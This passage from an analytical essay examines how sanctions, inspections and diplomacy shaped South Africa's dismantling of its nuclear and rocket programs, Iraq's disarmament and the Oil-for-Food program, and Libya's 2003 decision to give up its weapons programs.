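
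Isolation could well explain why South Africa went on to build a nuclear arsenal, but not why it built the pilot plant or began work on a nuclear device, since both came before the nuclear sanctions. De Klerk cited the arrival of Cuban troops in Angola from 1975 and South Africa's inability to count on outside help if attacked. In a crisis, South Africa planned to reveal the bombs privately to the United States or another major power, hoping to persuade it to intervene, and to consider a test if that failed. A country with a dependable ally would have had little use for such a plan. The arms embargo added to South Africa's insecurity by making conventional weapons harder to buy.

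### Why South Africa dismantled its bombs

In September 1985 President P. W. Botha's government limited the program to seven gun-type bombs, which ISIS attributes to concern about costs. Foreign banks had recently stopped renewing South African loans, so economic pressure may have contributed to the decision. But the program continued. The government later spent 36 million rand on bigger and better bomb-making facilities, and by ISIS's account Armscor finished four of the six bombs from August 1987 onward, when the 1986 act was already in force. The program was also cheap. Stumpf puts its total cost at less than 680 million rand, or about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate.

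De Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon asked officials how to dismantle the arsenal. The pilot plant closed on February 1, 1990, and de Klerk's written order followed on February 26. Technicians began taking the bombs apart that July and had essentially finished by the end of June 1991. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on July 10, 1991, but de Klerk did not tell parliament about the bombs until March 24, 1993, after months of accusations that the government was hiding enriched uranium. In September 1993, the IAEA concluded that South Africa's declared stock of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the pilot plant could have produced.

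De Klerk told parliament that the bombs had become unnecessary because the military threat had gone. A ceasefire took hold in Angola in August 1988, and an agreement that December provided for 50,000 Cuban troops to leave and for neighboring Namibia to become independent. The Soviet bloc collapsed the following year. The timing fits his explanation, but *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman 2001), which drew on dozens of interviews with South African nuclear policymakers, found only partial support for a security explanation, because the threat had always been remote and nuclear deterrence was of limited use against it.

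De Klerk also called the bombs an obstacle to better foreign relations, and economic isolation does seem to have mattered here. As long as apartheid lasted, South Africa would have gained very little by giving up the bombs. Once de Klerk began political reform, a return to normal trade became realistic, and the bombs stood in the way. Liberman finds partial support for this explanation too.

De Klerk did not mention the approach of majority rule, though it was probably the most important reason for dismantling the weapons. White leaders expected to hand power to the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, and did not want it to inherit nuclear weapons. Pabian notes that the government never admitted this. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* nevertheless accepts the end of apartheid as the main cause, as most earlier accounts do. The government also destroyed the design information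 along with the hardware, in secret, several years before the first democratic election, which supports this explanation. The end of the Angolan war made the bombs unnecessary but gave the government no reason to destroy the designs. Van Wyk and Möser (2019) attribute the decision to several domestic and regional causes, which seems right, since the same few years brought peace in Angola, the end of the Cold War and the start of reform.

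Sanctions could still deserve some credit for helping to end apartheid. *Assessing the Net Effects of Sanctions on the Proliferation* (Alexander 2012), a master's thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, presents South Africa as one of three cases in which sanctions proved useful against weapons programs. But sanctions probably played only a minor part in the dismantlement, so the case would fall just short of a success on Hufbauer and colleagues' scoring system. The nuclear sanctions alone did worse. Paul counts two clear successes and one moderate success among eleven cases of sanctions over nuclear safeguards between 1974 and 1990, and South Africa is not one of the three.

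### Penalties for missile suppliers

Missile sanctions put much of the pressure on the seller, who usually cares less about the sale than the buyer does about the weapon. Seven Western governments founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 and agreed on common export rules, with a strong presumption against selling rockets that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. The rules also cover space launchers, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also deliver a warhead. But the regime is not a treaty and has no penalties, and neither China nor the Soviet Union was a founding member.

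The US Congress added its own penalties in 1990. A foreign company that trades in missile technology against the regime's rules can lose American government contracts and export licenses for at least two years. The president can waive the penalties, which are heavier for trade in complete rockets or their main sections than for smaller parts.

The United States first used the law against China in 1991, when it penalized two state companies over missile sales to Pakistan. It waived the penalties in 1992 after China promised to follow the regime's guidelines. In August 1993 it imposed new ones after concluding that China had sent Pakistan parts for the M-11, a solid-fuel missile with a range of about 300 kilometers. These penalties mainly blocked exports of American satellites due to launch on Chinese rockets, so American manufacturers lost business too. The United States lifted them in late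 1994 in return for China's promise to stop exporting such missiles.

By then Pakistan probably already had complete M-11s, about 30 of them according to press reports. A formal finding that it had them would have triggered the heavier penalties. Washington put off that finding until 2000, when it waived the penalties on China in exchange for another promise. China seems to have stopped selling complete missiles, but Chinese companies also helped Pakistan make solid-fuel missiles at home. The penalties may therefore have affected Pakistan's imports more than the missile force it ended up with.

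The United States had more success with Russia. In 1991 the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos agreed to sell India cryogenic rocket engines, which burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen, and the technology to make them. The United States penalized Glavkosmos and the Indian space agency in May 1992. In July 1993 Russia agreed to deliver engines but withhold the technology, in return for access to the market for launching Western satellites and a paid role in the American space station program. India then had to develop its own engine, which first flew successfully in 2014.

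This long delay mostly affected India's satellite launches. Liquid hydrogen boils off and is hard to store, so cryogenic engines are very poorly suited to a missile that has to stand ready for launch. India had already tested its Agni ballistic missile in 1989 and built its later long-range missiles with solid fuel.

### The end of South Africa's rocket

South Africa also had a long-range rocket, which it described as a satellite launcher. A July 1989 test confirmed that the country had a program to build ballistic missiles similar to Israel's Jericho series, according to NTI's *South Africa Missile Overview*. In September 1991 the United States penalized South Africa for importing the technology from Israel. It waived penalties on Israel, which had promised to follow the regime's rules.

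Sokolski (1993), who was a Pentagon official and one of the American negotiators, describes what happened next in *Ending South Africa's Rocket Program*. The State Department expected the penalties to have little effect, since South Africa was already under so many sanctions. But de Klerk telephoned President Bush to protest, and a senior official hurriedly offered to lift the penalties if South Africa kept the rocket peaceful and accepted inspections. Sokolski objected that no inspector could guarantee the rocket would stay peaceful, because launchers and missiles come off the same production lines and a launcher can be reprogrammed as a weapon within hours.

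The Americans then changed their approach and argued that the rocket would lose money. At a dinner in Cape Town, Foreign Minister Pik Botha asked what South Africa would get for giving it up. Sokolski replied that the country would regain the use of up to a billion dollars and more than 1,000 trained engineers tied up in the project. After a briefing on the launch market by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, the government ended its subsidies and told the managers to find paying customers. They looked in Europe for a year and found almost none. Officials at the International Monetary Fund also indicated that new loans would be difficult if the government kept funding the rocket. South Africa abandoned it on June 30, 1993.

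Sokolski calls this a direct result of American efforts, which probably gives them too much credit. Armscor had been planning a new generation of bombs that a ballistic missile could most likely have carried, but de Klerk had canceled them, so the rocket no longer had a military purpose. The government also needed money for housing and schools. American pressure does seem to have ruled out the remaining option of continuing the rocket as a commercial project and perhaps covering its losses by selling the technology abroad.

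According to Sokolski, the United States used much the same approach to get Taiwan and South Korea to suspend their launcher programs in 1990 and 1991. Argentina gave up its Condor II missile after an offer that also included secondhand fighter jets and American investment. South Korea soon asked Washington to release it from its pledge, and in 2022 it put satellites into orbit with its own rocket.

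## Sanctions tied to weapons inspections: Iraq, 1990 to 2003

The UN Security Council insisted on having inspectors in Iraq from the start, whereas South Africa had dismantled its bombs in secret and let inspectors check afterwards. The Council kept Iraq under an almost total trade ban while the inspectors worked. By the end of 1996 almost nothing remained of Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but the sanctions lasted until 2003.

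### The bargain in Resolution 687

The Council adopted Resolution 661 on August 6, 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The resolution barred all states from buying Iraqi goods or selling anything to Iraq except medicine and, in humanitarian emergencies, food. Iraq looked like an ideal target for sanctions because oil earned about 95 percent of its foreign exchange and left the country mainly by pipeline. Saddam Hussein still kept his army in Kuwait until an American-led coalition drove it out in February 1991.

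The Council then began using the embargo to make Iraq disarm. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted that April, required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range over 150 kilometers, and all material and equipment for nuclear weapons. Iraq had to declare what it possessed within 15 days and accept inspections and long-term monitoring.

Under paragraph 22, the ban on Iraqi exports, including oil, would end once the Council had approved a plan for war compensation and agreed that Iraq had completed these steps. Lifting the ban on sales to Iraq depended on a vaguer test, a regular review of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices." The arms embargo would continue until the Council decided otherwise. Because relief required the Council's agreement, the United States could veto it even if the other fourteen members thought Iraq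 had disarmed.

### What the inspectors destroyed

The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Iraq at first hid most of its nuclear program. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq's declaration listed 23 buildings at its main nuclear research center but left out the enrichment plants and the sites for designing and building a weapon.

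Inspectors found those sites over the following months. Iraq had succeeded or nearly succeeded with two enrichment methods, centrifuges and large magnets that separate beams of uranium atoms by weight, according to the IAEA's January 2003 report to the Council. It had made only a few grams of weapons-usable material and still had serious problems to solve in building an implosion bomb. But according to ExportControls.info, Iraq expected its enrichment program to produce large amounts by the mid-1990s, and after invading Kuwait it had also started a crash program to make one weapon from reactor fuel already under IAEA inspection.

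By December 1998 the IAEA had removed all weapons-usable uranium and plutonium from Iraq and had destroyed or disabled the equipment for making more. According to UNSCOM (1998), it supervised the destruction of weapons and facilities including 48 long-range missiles, 38,537 chemical munitions (some of them empty), 690 tonnes of chemical agent and the country's main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam.

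Iraq destroyed many other weapons itself. In March 1992 it admitted that it had left some banned weapons out of its declarations, and said it had secretly destroyed them in the summer of 1991. It later claimed to have kept no records. According to an UNSCOM account reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), the undeclared weapons included 85 missiles, more than half of Iraq's chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons, and the secrecy made their destruction very hard to verify. For example, Iraq said it had destroyed 15 missile warheads at a site called Nibai on July 9, 1991, and produced a document to prove it. Aerial photographs from that day showed no warheads and no destruction. Most of the weapons were gone, but Iraq had lied about the details so often that inspectors could not trust its account of the rest.

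Monitoring was meant to stop Iraq from restarting its weapons programs. UNSCOM and the IAEA installed cameras and sensors at factories, put seals on sensitive equipment and made unannounced visits. The IAEA collected water, sediment and plants from Iraq's waterways twice a year and wiped surfaces in factories and laboratories for traces of radioactive material. The sampling worked well partly because the Council had banned nearly all nuclear activity in Iraq, so almost any unexplained trace would have been suspicious. In a country with power reactors, traces of uranium may have an innocent source.

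The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing them. They did not return until November 2002. While they were away, the IAEA studied satellite images, which it considered no substitute for inspections on the ground (IAEA 2003). In its first two months back, it carried out 139 inspections at 106 sites and found no sign of nuclear work. At most of the suspect sites it checked for changes since 1998, the equipment had decayed so badly that restarting would have required major renovation.

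### Where the oil money went

In August 1991 the Council offered to let Iraq sell a limited amount of oil to pay for food and medicine, with 30 percent of the proceeds going to war compensation. Iraq refused, objecting to UN control of the money. The Council made a revised offer in Resolution 986 of April 1995. Iraq accepted it only after another year of economic decline, and the Oil-for-Food program began in December 1996.

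Under the program, Iraq chose who bought its oil and sold it at prices the UN approved. The buyers paid into a UN escrow account that Iraq could not draw on. Iraq then signed contracts for food, medicine and other civilian goods, and the UN paid the suppliers from the account. The Council's sanctions committee could delay or block any contract, and American officials checked the contracts for items that might help a weapons program. The Council at first capped oil sales at $1 billion every 90 days, then raised the cap in 1998 and removed it in 1999.

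The UN-appointed Independent Inquiry Committee, led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, later traced the money. Its *Report on Programme Manipulation* puts total oil sales at $64.2 billion and Iraq's purchases of civilian goods at $34.5 billion. Most of the rest went to war compensation and to UN-run relief in the Kurdish north.

The concession that let Iraq choose its customers proved costly. Iraq favored companies from friendly countries, especially permanent members of the Council, and Russian companies received almost a third of the oil. From mid-1999 Iraq made suppliers pay "transportation" fees, and a year later it added a general kickback of about 10 percent. Suppliers raised their prices to recover these payments, so the money came out of the escrow account. From late 2000 to late 2002 Iraq also charged oil buyers an illegal fee of 10 to 30 cents a barrel.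 These schemes raised about $1.8 billion.

Smuggling brought in far more. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Management of the Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005) estimates that Iraq sold about $11 billion of oil outside UN control between 1991 and 2003. More than half went to Jordan, which bought Iraqi oil openly throughout that period. The trade grew quickly after a pipeline to Syria reopened in 2000. UN inspectors could do little about it because their job was to check only the oil and goods that passed through the program.

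| Year | Oil sold through the UN (million barrels) | Oil available for smuggling (million barrels) | Share of exports outside UN control | Value of oil sold outside the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 246 | 39 | 14% | $0.7 billion |
| 1998 | 546 | 53 | 9% | $0.3 billion |
| 1999 | 728 | 67 | 8% | $0.7 billion |
| 2000 | 704 | 105 | 13% | $1.4 billion |
| 2001 | 620 | 151 | 20% | $2.1 billion |
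| 2002 | 462 | 152 | 25% | $2.5 billion |

The Independent Inquiry Committee estimated the smuggling volumes in the table by subtracting known uses from Iraq's total production. From 1997 on, smuggling and kickbacks gave the government about $10.2 billion, or roughly a seventh of the value of all the oil it exported. More than half of the smuggling income came as goods or debt relief instead of cash. The UN thus kept most of Iraq's oil money from Saddam, but the share it kept from him shrank every year after 1999.

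### What Iraq still had in 2003

After the 2003 invasion ended Saddam's rule, an American-led team called the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for weapons, read captured documents and questioned detained officials. Many detainees feared prosecution and had reason to mislead their questioners. But the findings embarrassed the government that had sent the team, which makes them more believable.

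*Regime Strategic Intent* and the accompanying chapters of the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report conclude that Saddam ended the nuclear program in 1991. The group found no concerted effort to restart it. The government stopped nuclear scientists from leaving and found them other work, but their expertise gradually faded. Iraq also destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and apparently made none afterward. It could probably have produced large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months. Nerve agent would have taken up to two years and required imported chemicals.

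The biological program lasted longer. Iraq greatly expanded its Al Hakam facility between 1992 and 1994 while claiming it was a plant for biopesticide and animal feed. By late 1995 the economy was at its lowest point, and the Iraq Survey Group judges that the government gave up the program because its discovery would have ruined any chance of sanctions relief. This is probably the clearest case of the sanctions changing an Iraqi decision about weapons. They weren't the only cause, though. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programs, defected in August 1995, which made the biological program much harder to hide.

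Missiles were the exception to the general decline. Resolution 687 allowed ranges of up to 150 kilometers, so Iraq could legally keep its engineers and factories busy. After the inspectors left, it imported at least 380 rocket engines and drew up designs for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometers. None of those designs reached production, but a shorter-range missile, the Al Samoud II, did. It exceeded the limit by about 30 kilometers, and Iraq was destroying its Al Samoud II missiles on UN orders when the invasion began.

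The Iraq Survey Group believed that Saddam's main aim throughout was to end the sanctions while keeping the knowledge needed to rebuild his weapons later. He had no written plan for rebuilding them, and the group inferred his intentions largely from what his subordinates understood him to want. They expected him to focus on missiles and battlefield chemical weapons, mainly because of Iran, which Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988.

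### War damage, inspections and import controls

Bombing in 1991 badly damaged Iraq's known nuclear sites and crippled its chemical weapons industry. But the bombing could target only sites that intelligence agencies had identified. The coalition did not know what Al Hakam was for, and the site stood until UNSCOM demolished it in 1996.

Inspections accounted for most of the remaining disarmament. Inspectors uncovered the hidden enrichment program, removed the nuclear material and destroyed what the bombs had missed. Inspections also deserve some credit for the weapons Iraq destroyed itself, largely to keep inspectors from finding them. The inspectors' right to be in Iraq came from the ceasefire after Iraq lost the war, so military force contributed to these results too.

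Import controls made it harder for Iraq to rebuild its weapons programs, though they could not destroy what it already had. Lopez and Cortright (2004), two American sanctions scholars, report that Iraqi military spending fell from more than $15 billion in 1989 to less than $1.4 billion a year in the 1990s. A multinational naval force searched more than 12,000 ships over ten years. In August 1995, after a tip from Israel, the CIA intercepted 115 missile gyroscopes in Jordan on their way to Iraq. Another shipment of gyroscopes had already got through the embargo, but Iraqi officials dumped it in the Tigris River because inspectors were in the country. UNSCOM recovered it a month after the Jordan interception.

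The four years without inspectors come closest to testing sanctions alone. Iraq had growing illegal income and a leader who wanted weapons, but it did not restart its nuclear, chemical or biological programs. It did make progress on missiles, for which it had legal factories and willing foreign suppliers. Saddam also feared an American attack if he were caught, so sanctions may not explain all of Iraq's restraint. For the nuclear program, a reasonable reading is that war and inspections removed nearly everything that existed in 1991, and sanctions were an important reason the program did not come back.

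### The case that sanctions worked

Lopez and Cortright go further and argue that sanctions made the inspections possible. Iraq rejected long-term monitoring in 1991 but accepted it in November 1993, after seeking assurances that sanctions would then be lifted. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, recalled that sanctions "were what sustained my operation almost for the whole time." An inspection report published by the United Nations (1992) records that Iraqi officials told the IAEA they were now cooperating to remove an important obstacle to the lifting of sanctions.

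However, sanctions did not always get inspectors in. After the inspectors left, Iraq kept them out for almost four years despite the sanctions. It agreed to let them return in September 2002, when the United States was openly preparing for war. Force, or the threat of it, explains that concession much better than sanctions do.

Critics also doubted that the sanctions could last. Charles Duelfer, who headed the Iraq Survey Group when it reported, told a Senate committee that Iraq had been eroding the sanctions until the attacks of September 11, 2001, as Salon (2004) reported. His team thought that by late 1999 both the oil and trade bans had been close to ending in practice. Lopez and Cortright reply that the Council restored support for sanctions in May 2002, when it adopted a "smart" version that allowed most civilian trade and focused on weapons-related goods. That may well have made the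 embargo easier to defend politically. But smuggling reached its highest annual value in 2002, so the reform had not yet stopped it.

The White House's *Global Message* (2004) emphasized a different finding, that Saddam intended to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. The evidence supports this, but it is an odd argument against sanctions, because if Saddam was waiting for them to end, they were restraining him. But it also shows that the restraint depended on keeping at least the arms and technology controls indefinitely.

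In *Suspend Sanctions Against Iraq*, Cortright and Lopez (1999) had themselves called for suspending the economic sanctions, arguing that these had already achieved their aims and that the harm to ordinary Iraqis far outweighed the remaining gains. Their two positions are compatible if most of the sanctions' benefit after 1998 came from the embargo on weapons and dual-use goods. The general trade ban is harder to justify for those later years.

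### Why disarmament did not end the sanctions

Iraq's conduct gave the Council good reasons to keep the sanctions in place. Iraq denied having produced the nerve agent VX until 1995, then raised its admitted total from 240 kilograms to 3.9 tonnes by June 1996. It coached witnesses for years to support a false story about when it had destroyed some missile launchers. Even in the nuclear field, where the IAEA had no major disarmament issues left by the end of 1998, the agency noted that it had no evidence Iraq had given up its program for good.

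American policy gave Iraq little reason to comply. In May 1991, seven weeks after Resolution 687, President George H. W. Bush said that he did not want the sanctions lifted while Saddam was in power. In March 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States disagreed with countries that wanted to lift sanctions once Iraq met its weapons obligations. These statements contradicted paragraph 22, but the United States could act on them by vetoing any move to lift the sanctions. The United States also refused to reward partial steps. According to Lopez and Cortright, when Iraq accepted monitoring, Russia and France wanted the Council only to take note of it, but the United States and Britain blocked this.

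Made-up numbers can illustrate the effect on Saddam's incentives. Suppose that ending sanctions was worth $10 billion a year to him, but he saw only a 5 percent chance that full disclosure would end them. Disclosure would then be worth $500 million a year to him, but it would also risk showing Iran how weak he was. Smuggling earned Iraq almost three times that amount in 2000 and required no disclosure.

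Saddam's behavior fits this fairly well. He partly cooperated while Russia, France and Ekeus encouraged him to expect relief. The Iraq Survey Group reports that by 1998 he had decided the Council would not lift the sanctions, even though he believed he had met its demands. Iraq ended cooperation with UNSCOM on October 31, 1998, the day President Clinton signed a law making Saddam's removal official American policy. The break had been building since August, so the law was not its only cause. But Alexander argues more generally that threatening to remove a government weakens its reason to give up weapons, and Iraq is a good example.

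The Council tried to restore the bargain in December 1999 with Resolution 1284, which offered to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated with a new inspection body. Iraq rejected it. By then its illegal income was rising, and an earlier promise of relief had gone unfulfilled. Iraq remained under suspicion, and in 2003 the United States invaded on the basis of mistaken intelligence that Iraq still had banned weapons.

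### The human cost

The trade ban hit a country where war had just damaged power stations, water treatment plants and sewage plants. Experts working for the Independent Inquiry Committee estimated that by 1994–1995 average food supplies had fallen below 2,000 calories per person a day. In southern and central Iraq, the share of young children who were stunted (too short for their age because of poor diet and illness) rose from about 18 percent in 1991 to more than 30 percent in 1996. After Oil-for-Food deliveries began, food supplies recovered to between 2,500 and 3,000 calories, and by 1999 stunting had fallen to about 22 percent. The diet still lacked vitamins and minerals, and the Council's committee delayed medical equipment and repairs.

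The number of deaths is much less certain. In 1999 the UN children's agency, UNICEF, published a survey carried out with the Iraqi government. It found that deaths of children under five in southern and central Iraq had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. UNICEF calculated that half a million fewer young children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if the earlier decline in child mortality had continued. Opponents of the sanctions cited this figure for years.

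It was almost certainly wrong. *Changing Views on Child Mortality and Economic Sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) compared the survey with several conducted after Saddam's fall, in which mothers reported no large and lasting rise in child deaths after 1991. The paper concluded that Saddam's government had manipulated the 1999 data to turn opinion against the sanctions. The Volcker inquiry's experts had already found the mortality data inconsistent. They estimated up to 68,000 additional deaths of children under five between 1991 and 1995, and found no reliable figures for later years.

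The harm was serious even without the half-million figure, since a fraction of 68,000 deaths would still be terrible. Responsibility is hard to divide, because war damage contributed and the Iraqi government turned down limited oil sales for five years. The hardship put little pressure on Saddam, and the experts found that distributing food rations gave his government more control over the population.

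The best-known recent estimate of deaths linked to sanctions worldwide comes from *Effects of International Sanctions on Age-Specific Mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025), published in *The Lancet Global Health*. The study used data on 152 countries from 1971 to 2021 and associated unilateral sanctions, those imposed without the UN, with about 564,000 deaths a year (statistical margin about 368,000 to 761,000). But governments often impose sanctions on countries that already have wars, coups or failing economies, which also kill people, and statistical adjustments can only partly separate the causes. Many poor countries also lack complete death records, so some of the data are estimates.

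The study found no statistically clear effect for UN sanctions. That result can't settle what effect sanctions had in Iraq, because most UN sanctions have been far narrower than the ban on nearly all trade that Iraq faced.

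## Trading sanctions relief for disarmament: Libya, 1992 to 2003

Unlike Iraq, which never received the relief that the Security Council had offered it for disarming, Libya received sanctions relief in return for its concessions. The UN suspended its sanctions on Libya in 1999, after Muammar Gaddafi's government surrendered two bombing suspects. The United States lifted most of its own sanctions in 2004, after Gaddafi gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programs. For a few years American and British officials held up the deal as a model for other governments. In 2011, NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Gaddafi.

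### Sanctions over the Lockerbie bombing

Gaddafi took power in 1969 and was soon trying to buy a nuclear weapon, first from China and later from Pakistan and India, but all three refused. The United States began restricting trade with Libya in the 1970s, mainly over its support for terrorism, and banned nearly all of it in January 1986. On December 21, 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Another bomb brought down a French airliner over Niger the following year.

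In March 1992, after Libya refused to hand over two intelligence agents charged with the Lockerbie bombing, the Security Council banned flights to and from the country and sales of arms and aircraft parts to it. In November 1993 it froze Libyan funds abroad and banned sales of some oil equipment, but let Libya keep exporting oil. A 1996 American law exposed foreign companies to penalties for large investments in Libyan oil and gas. Jentleson and Whytock write in *Who "Won" Libya?* that the law angered European governments so much that it weakened international cooperation against Libya.

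Libya's economy shrank by 30 percent in 1993, and inflation reached 50 percent the next year. Sanctions, low oil prices and Gaddafi's mismanagement were all to blame. But the UN demands were about the suspects, compensation and terrorism, so keeping or giving up the nuclear program would not affect whether the UN sanctions ended.

### A nuclear program bought on the black market

Libya restarted its nuclear work in July 1995, while the UN sanctions were in full force. Its earlier efforts had mostly failed. American pressure had stopped a Belgian uranium-processing deal and an Argentine sale of equipment for separating plutonium. A Japanese company supplied a uranium-processing plant in 1986, but it came without assembly instructions and stayed in pieces until 1998.

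Libya therefore turned to A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear weapons program who ran a private network selling centrifuge technology. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) describes Libya's dealings with the network. In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges of an old type and parts for 200 more. It obtained two newer machines in 2000 and eventually ordered 10,000 of that type, along with the equipment to run them. It also acquired weapon design and manufacturing documents and about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. The network used suppliers in 13 countries. The embargo had worked against governments and established companies, but it was much less effective against middlemen who spread their orders this widely.

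Libya's purchases did not amount to a working program. The parts it bought for the newer centrifuges included no rotating parts, which are the hardest to make. Libya had enriched no uranium, and the IAEA found no sign of work on a weapon. The Washington Times (2008) reported that the blueprints were incomplete. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes three decades of repeated failure.

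Libya's leaders may nonetheless have believed they were giving up something valuable. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist, interviewed officials in Tripoli in 2005 and 2006. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, she reports that Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the head of the nuclear program both thought Libya had been five years from a weapon in 2003. She considers this clearly unrealistic, but they may have believed it at the time.

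### From the Lockerbie trial to the BBC China

By 1997 the UN sanctions were losing support. Arab and African governments wanted them lifted, and Russia and Nelson Mandela backed a compromise over the trial. In August 1998 the United States and Britain proposed that Scottish judges try the suspects in the Netherlands. The UN would suspend its sanctions once the two men arrived, but American sanctions would remain until Libya gave up its weapons programs. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on the negotiations, argues that separating the two issues let Libya concede one at a time. The suspects arrived on April 5, 1999, after UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had assured Gaddafi in writing that the trial would not be used to undermine his government.

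Secret talks with the United States and Britain began the next month. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, later wrote that Libya offered at the first meeting to end its weapons programs. The Clinton administration concentrated on Lockerbie instead, partly because the victims' families insisted and partly because American intelligence saw no imminent threat. It is hard to know how serious the offer was. Libya bought its newer centrifuges and its weapon design over the following three years, perhaps in case the talks failed.

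The Americans suspended the talks during the 2000 election campaign and resumed them in October 2001. In early 2003 Saif al-Islam told British intelligence that Libya wanted to discuss its weapons. Three meetings on weapons that spring and summer achieved little, although Libya agreed in August to pay $2.7 billion to the Lockerbie families. When Stephen Kappes of the CIA met Gaddafi in September, Gaddafi angrily denied having any banned weapons.

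In early October the United States and its partners diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to the Italian port of Taranto, acting on information from inside Khan's network. They removed five containers of centrifuge parts that the ship's papers listed as used machine parts. They missed another container, according to Arms Control Today. Four days after the seizure, Kappes and a British colleague flew to Libya with the evidence.

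A team of American and British experts began work on October 19, but the Libyans still said the nuclear program was for electricity. On November 20 Kappes gave them a recording of Khan discussing the purchases with the head of their program. During the team's second visit, from December 1 to 12, the Libyans admitted that they had wanted a weapon and handed over the warhead design. On December 19, 2003, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles and accept inspections.

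*One Year Later in Libya* (Cirincione and Prasad, 2004) reports that within a year inspectors had visited ten previously undisclosed nuclear sites and the key components had been removed or destroyed. Everything Libya had bought from Khan's network and declared was out of the country by September 2004.

### What changed Gaddafi's mind

Economic pressure explains why Libya wanted a deal much better than it explains the timing. Gaddafi restarted the nuclear program during some of the economy's worst years. When he gave it up in 2003, the UN sanctions had been suspended for more than four years and oil prices had recovered. Libya's oil revenue averaged almost $12 billion a year from 2000 to 2003, twice the 1998 figure.

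But American sanctions still withheld technology that Libya could not easily replace. American companies had built much of its oil industry, and by 2003 output was half its 1970s peak. The head of the state oil company said in 1999 that his staff were reconditioning parts from junkyards. Jentleson and Whytock describe a long dispute between officials who wanted foreign investment and hard-liners who wanted to keep defying the West. In 1998 Gaddafi sided with those who wanted investment. Braut-Hegghammer's interviews support this account, since officials used the prospect of an oil revival to persuade him to abandon the program.

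Libya approached the British before the invasion of Iraq, and it disclosed its warhead design before American troops captured Saddam Hussein. Vice President Dick Cheney credited the war with Libya's decision to disarm, noting that Gaddafi came forward five days after the capture, but Libya's earlier steps fit this explanation poorly. William Tobey, then on the White House's National Security Council staff, recalls that the capture made the final step harder. Gaddafi worried about appearing to have surrendered, and he feared that admitting to the weapons would give the Americans a reason to attack. Prime Minister Tony Blair had to telephone him to save the agreement.

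Earlier threats had not worked either. Libya's foreign minister recalled that in 2001 Algeria's president passed on a warning that President George W. Bush would destroy Libya's weapons if Gaddafi kept them. Around the end of that year, Libya paid Khan $100 million to $200 million for an enrichment plant. Fear may still have contributed to the approach in early 2003, when American forces were gathering around Iraq.

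Exposure of the procurement network fits the timing best. Six months of talks had produced mostly denials, but foreign experts were in Libya about two weeks after the seizure. Libya admitted more as the Americans and British revealed more of what they knew. The seizure also made the program less valuable, because Libya depended on a supplier whose shipments the CIA could now track.

Bush and Blair also helped by keeping the ship's seizure secret, although John Bolton, a senior State Department official who did not know about the talks, had planned a press conference about it. Saif al-Islam said the secrecy convinced his father that they were not looking for an excuse for war. Exposure alone was probably not enough, because without the prospect of sanctions relief, Libya would have had little reason to open its sites to the countries that had caught it.

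Jentleson and Whytock conclude that force and diplomacy worked together. In their view, a government applying pressure needs demands in proportion to its means, rewards that match the target's concessions, and a credible threat if the target refuses. In the 1980s the United States had a credible threat but wanted Gaddafi removed from power. In the early 1990s it made narrower demands and had UN support, but it rejected Libyan approaches. It met all three conditions only from 1999. Their explanation fits the sequence of events well, but one case is not enough to separate the effects of these conditions from those of other changes, such as Gaddafi's growing fear of al-Qaeda and other Islamist opponents.

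Researchers also disagree about whether sanctions worked in Libya. Alexander considers them useful there, while Reardon (2010), in *Nuclear Bargaining*, finds that sanctions failed and inducements succeeded. Part of this disagreement is about labels, because the main inducement was an end to sanctions.

### Why the United States had to accept Gaddafi

Gaddafi would not trade his weapons for sanctions relief if he thought he would lose power by disarming. Suppose an end to American sanctions was worth $20 billion to him, his nuclear program $5 billion, and staying in power $200 billion. The trade would leave him $15 billion better off. But if disarming raised his chance of losing power by 7.5 percentage points, the expected loss would also be $15 billion, leaving no net gain. A threat to attack him if he kept the program would help only if he believed he would be safer without it.

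This is why the Libyans asked for reassurance before surrendering the Lockerbie suspects, again before accepting responsibility for the bombing, and again before the December announcement. Some American officials wanted to demand more of Libya. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly argued for adding democracy and human rights to the agenda, which would have made it harder for Gaddafi to believe that the Americans would let him stay in power.

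Jentleson and Whytock date the American shift away from overthrowing Gaddafi to 1991, while *They Will Laugh at Us* dates it to 1998. If the earlier date is right, dropping the goal was not enough to make Libya disarm, because Libya kept its nuclear program for another twelve years. Gaddafi may not have believed that the goal had changed.

The United States and the UN released the benefits in steps, so that Libya had to act before it received most of them:

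| Libya's step | What it received |
|---|---|
| Surrendered the Lockerbie suspects, April 1999 | UN sanctions suspended the same month |
| Accepted responsibility and agreed to pay compensation, August 2003 | UN sanctions ended in September 2003; American sanctions stayed |
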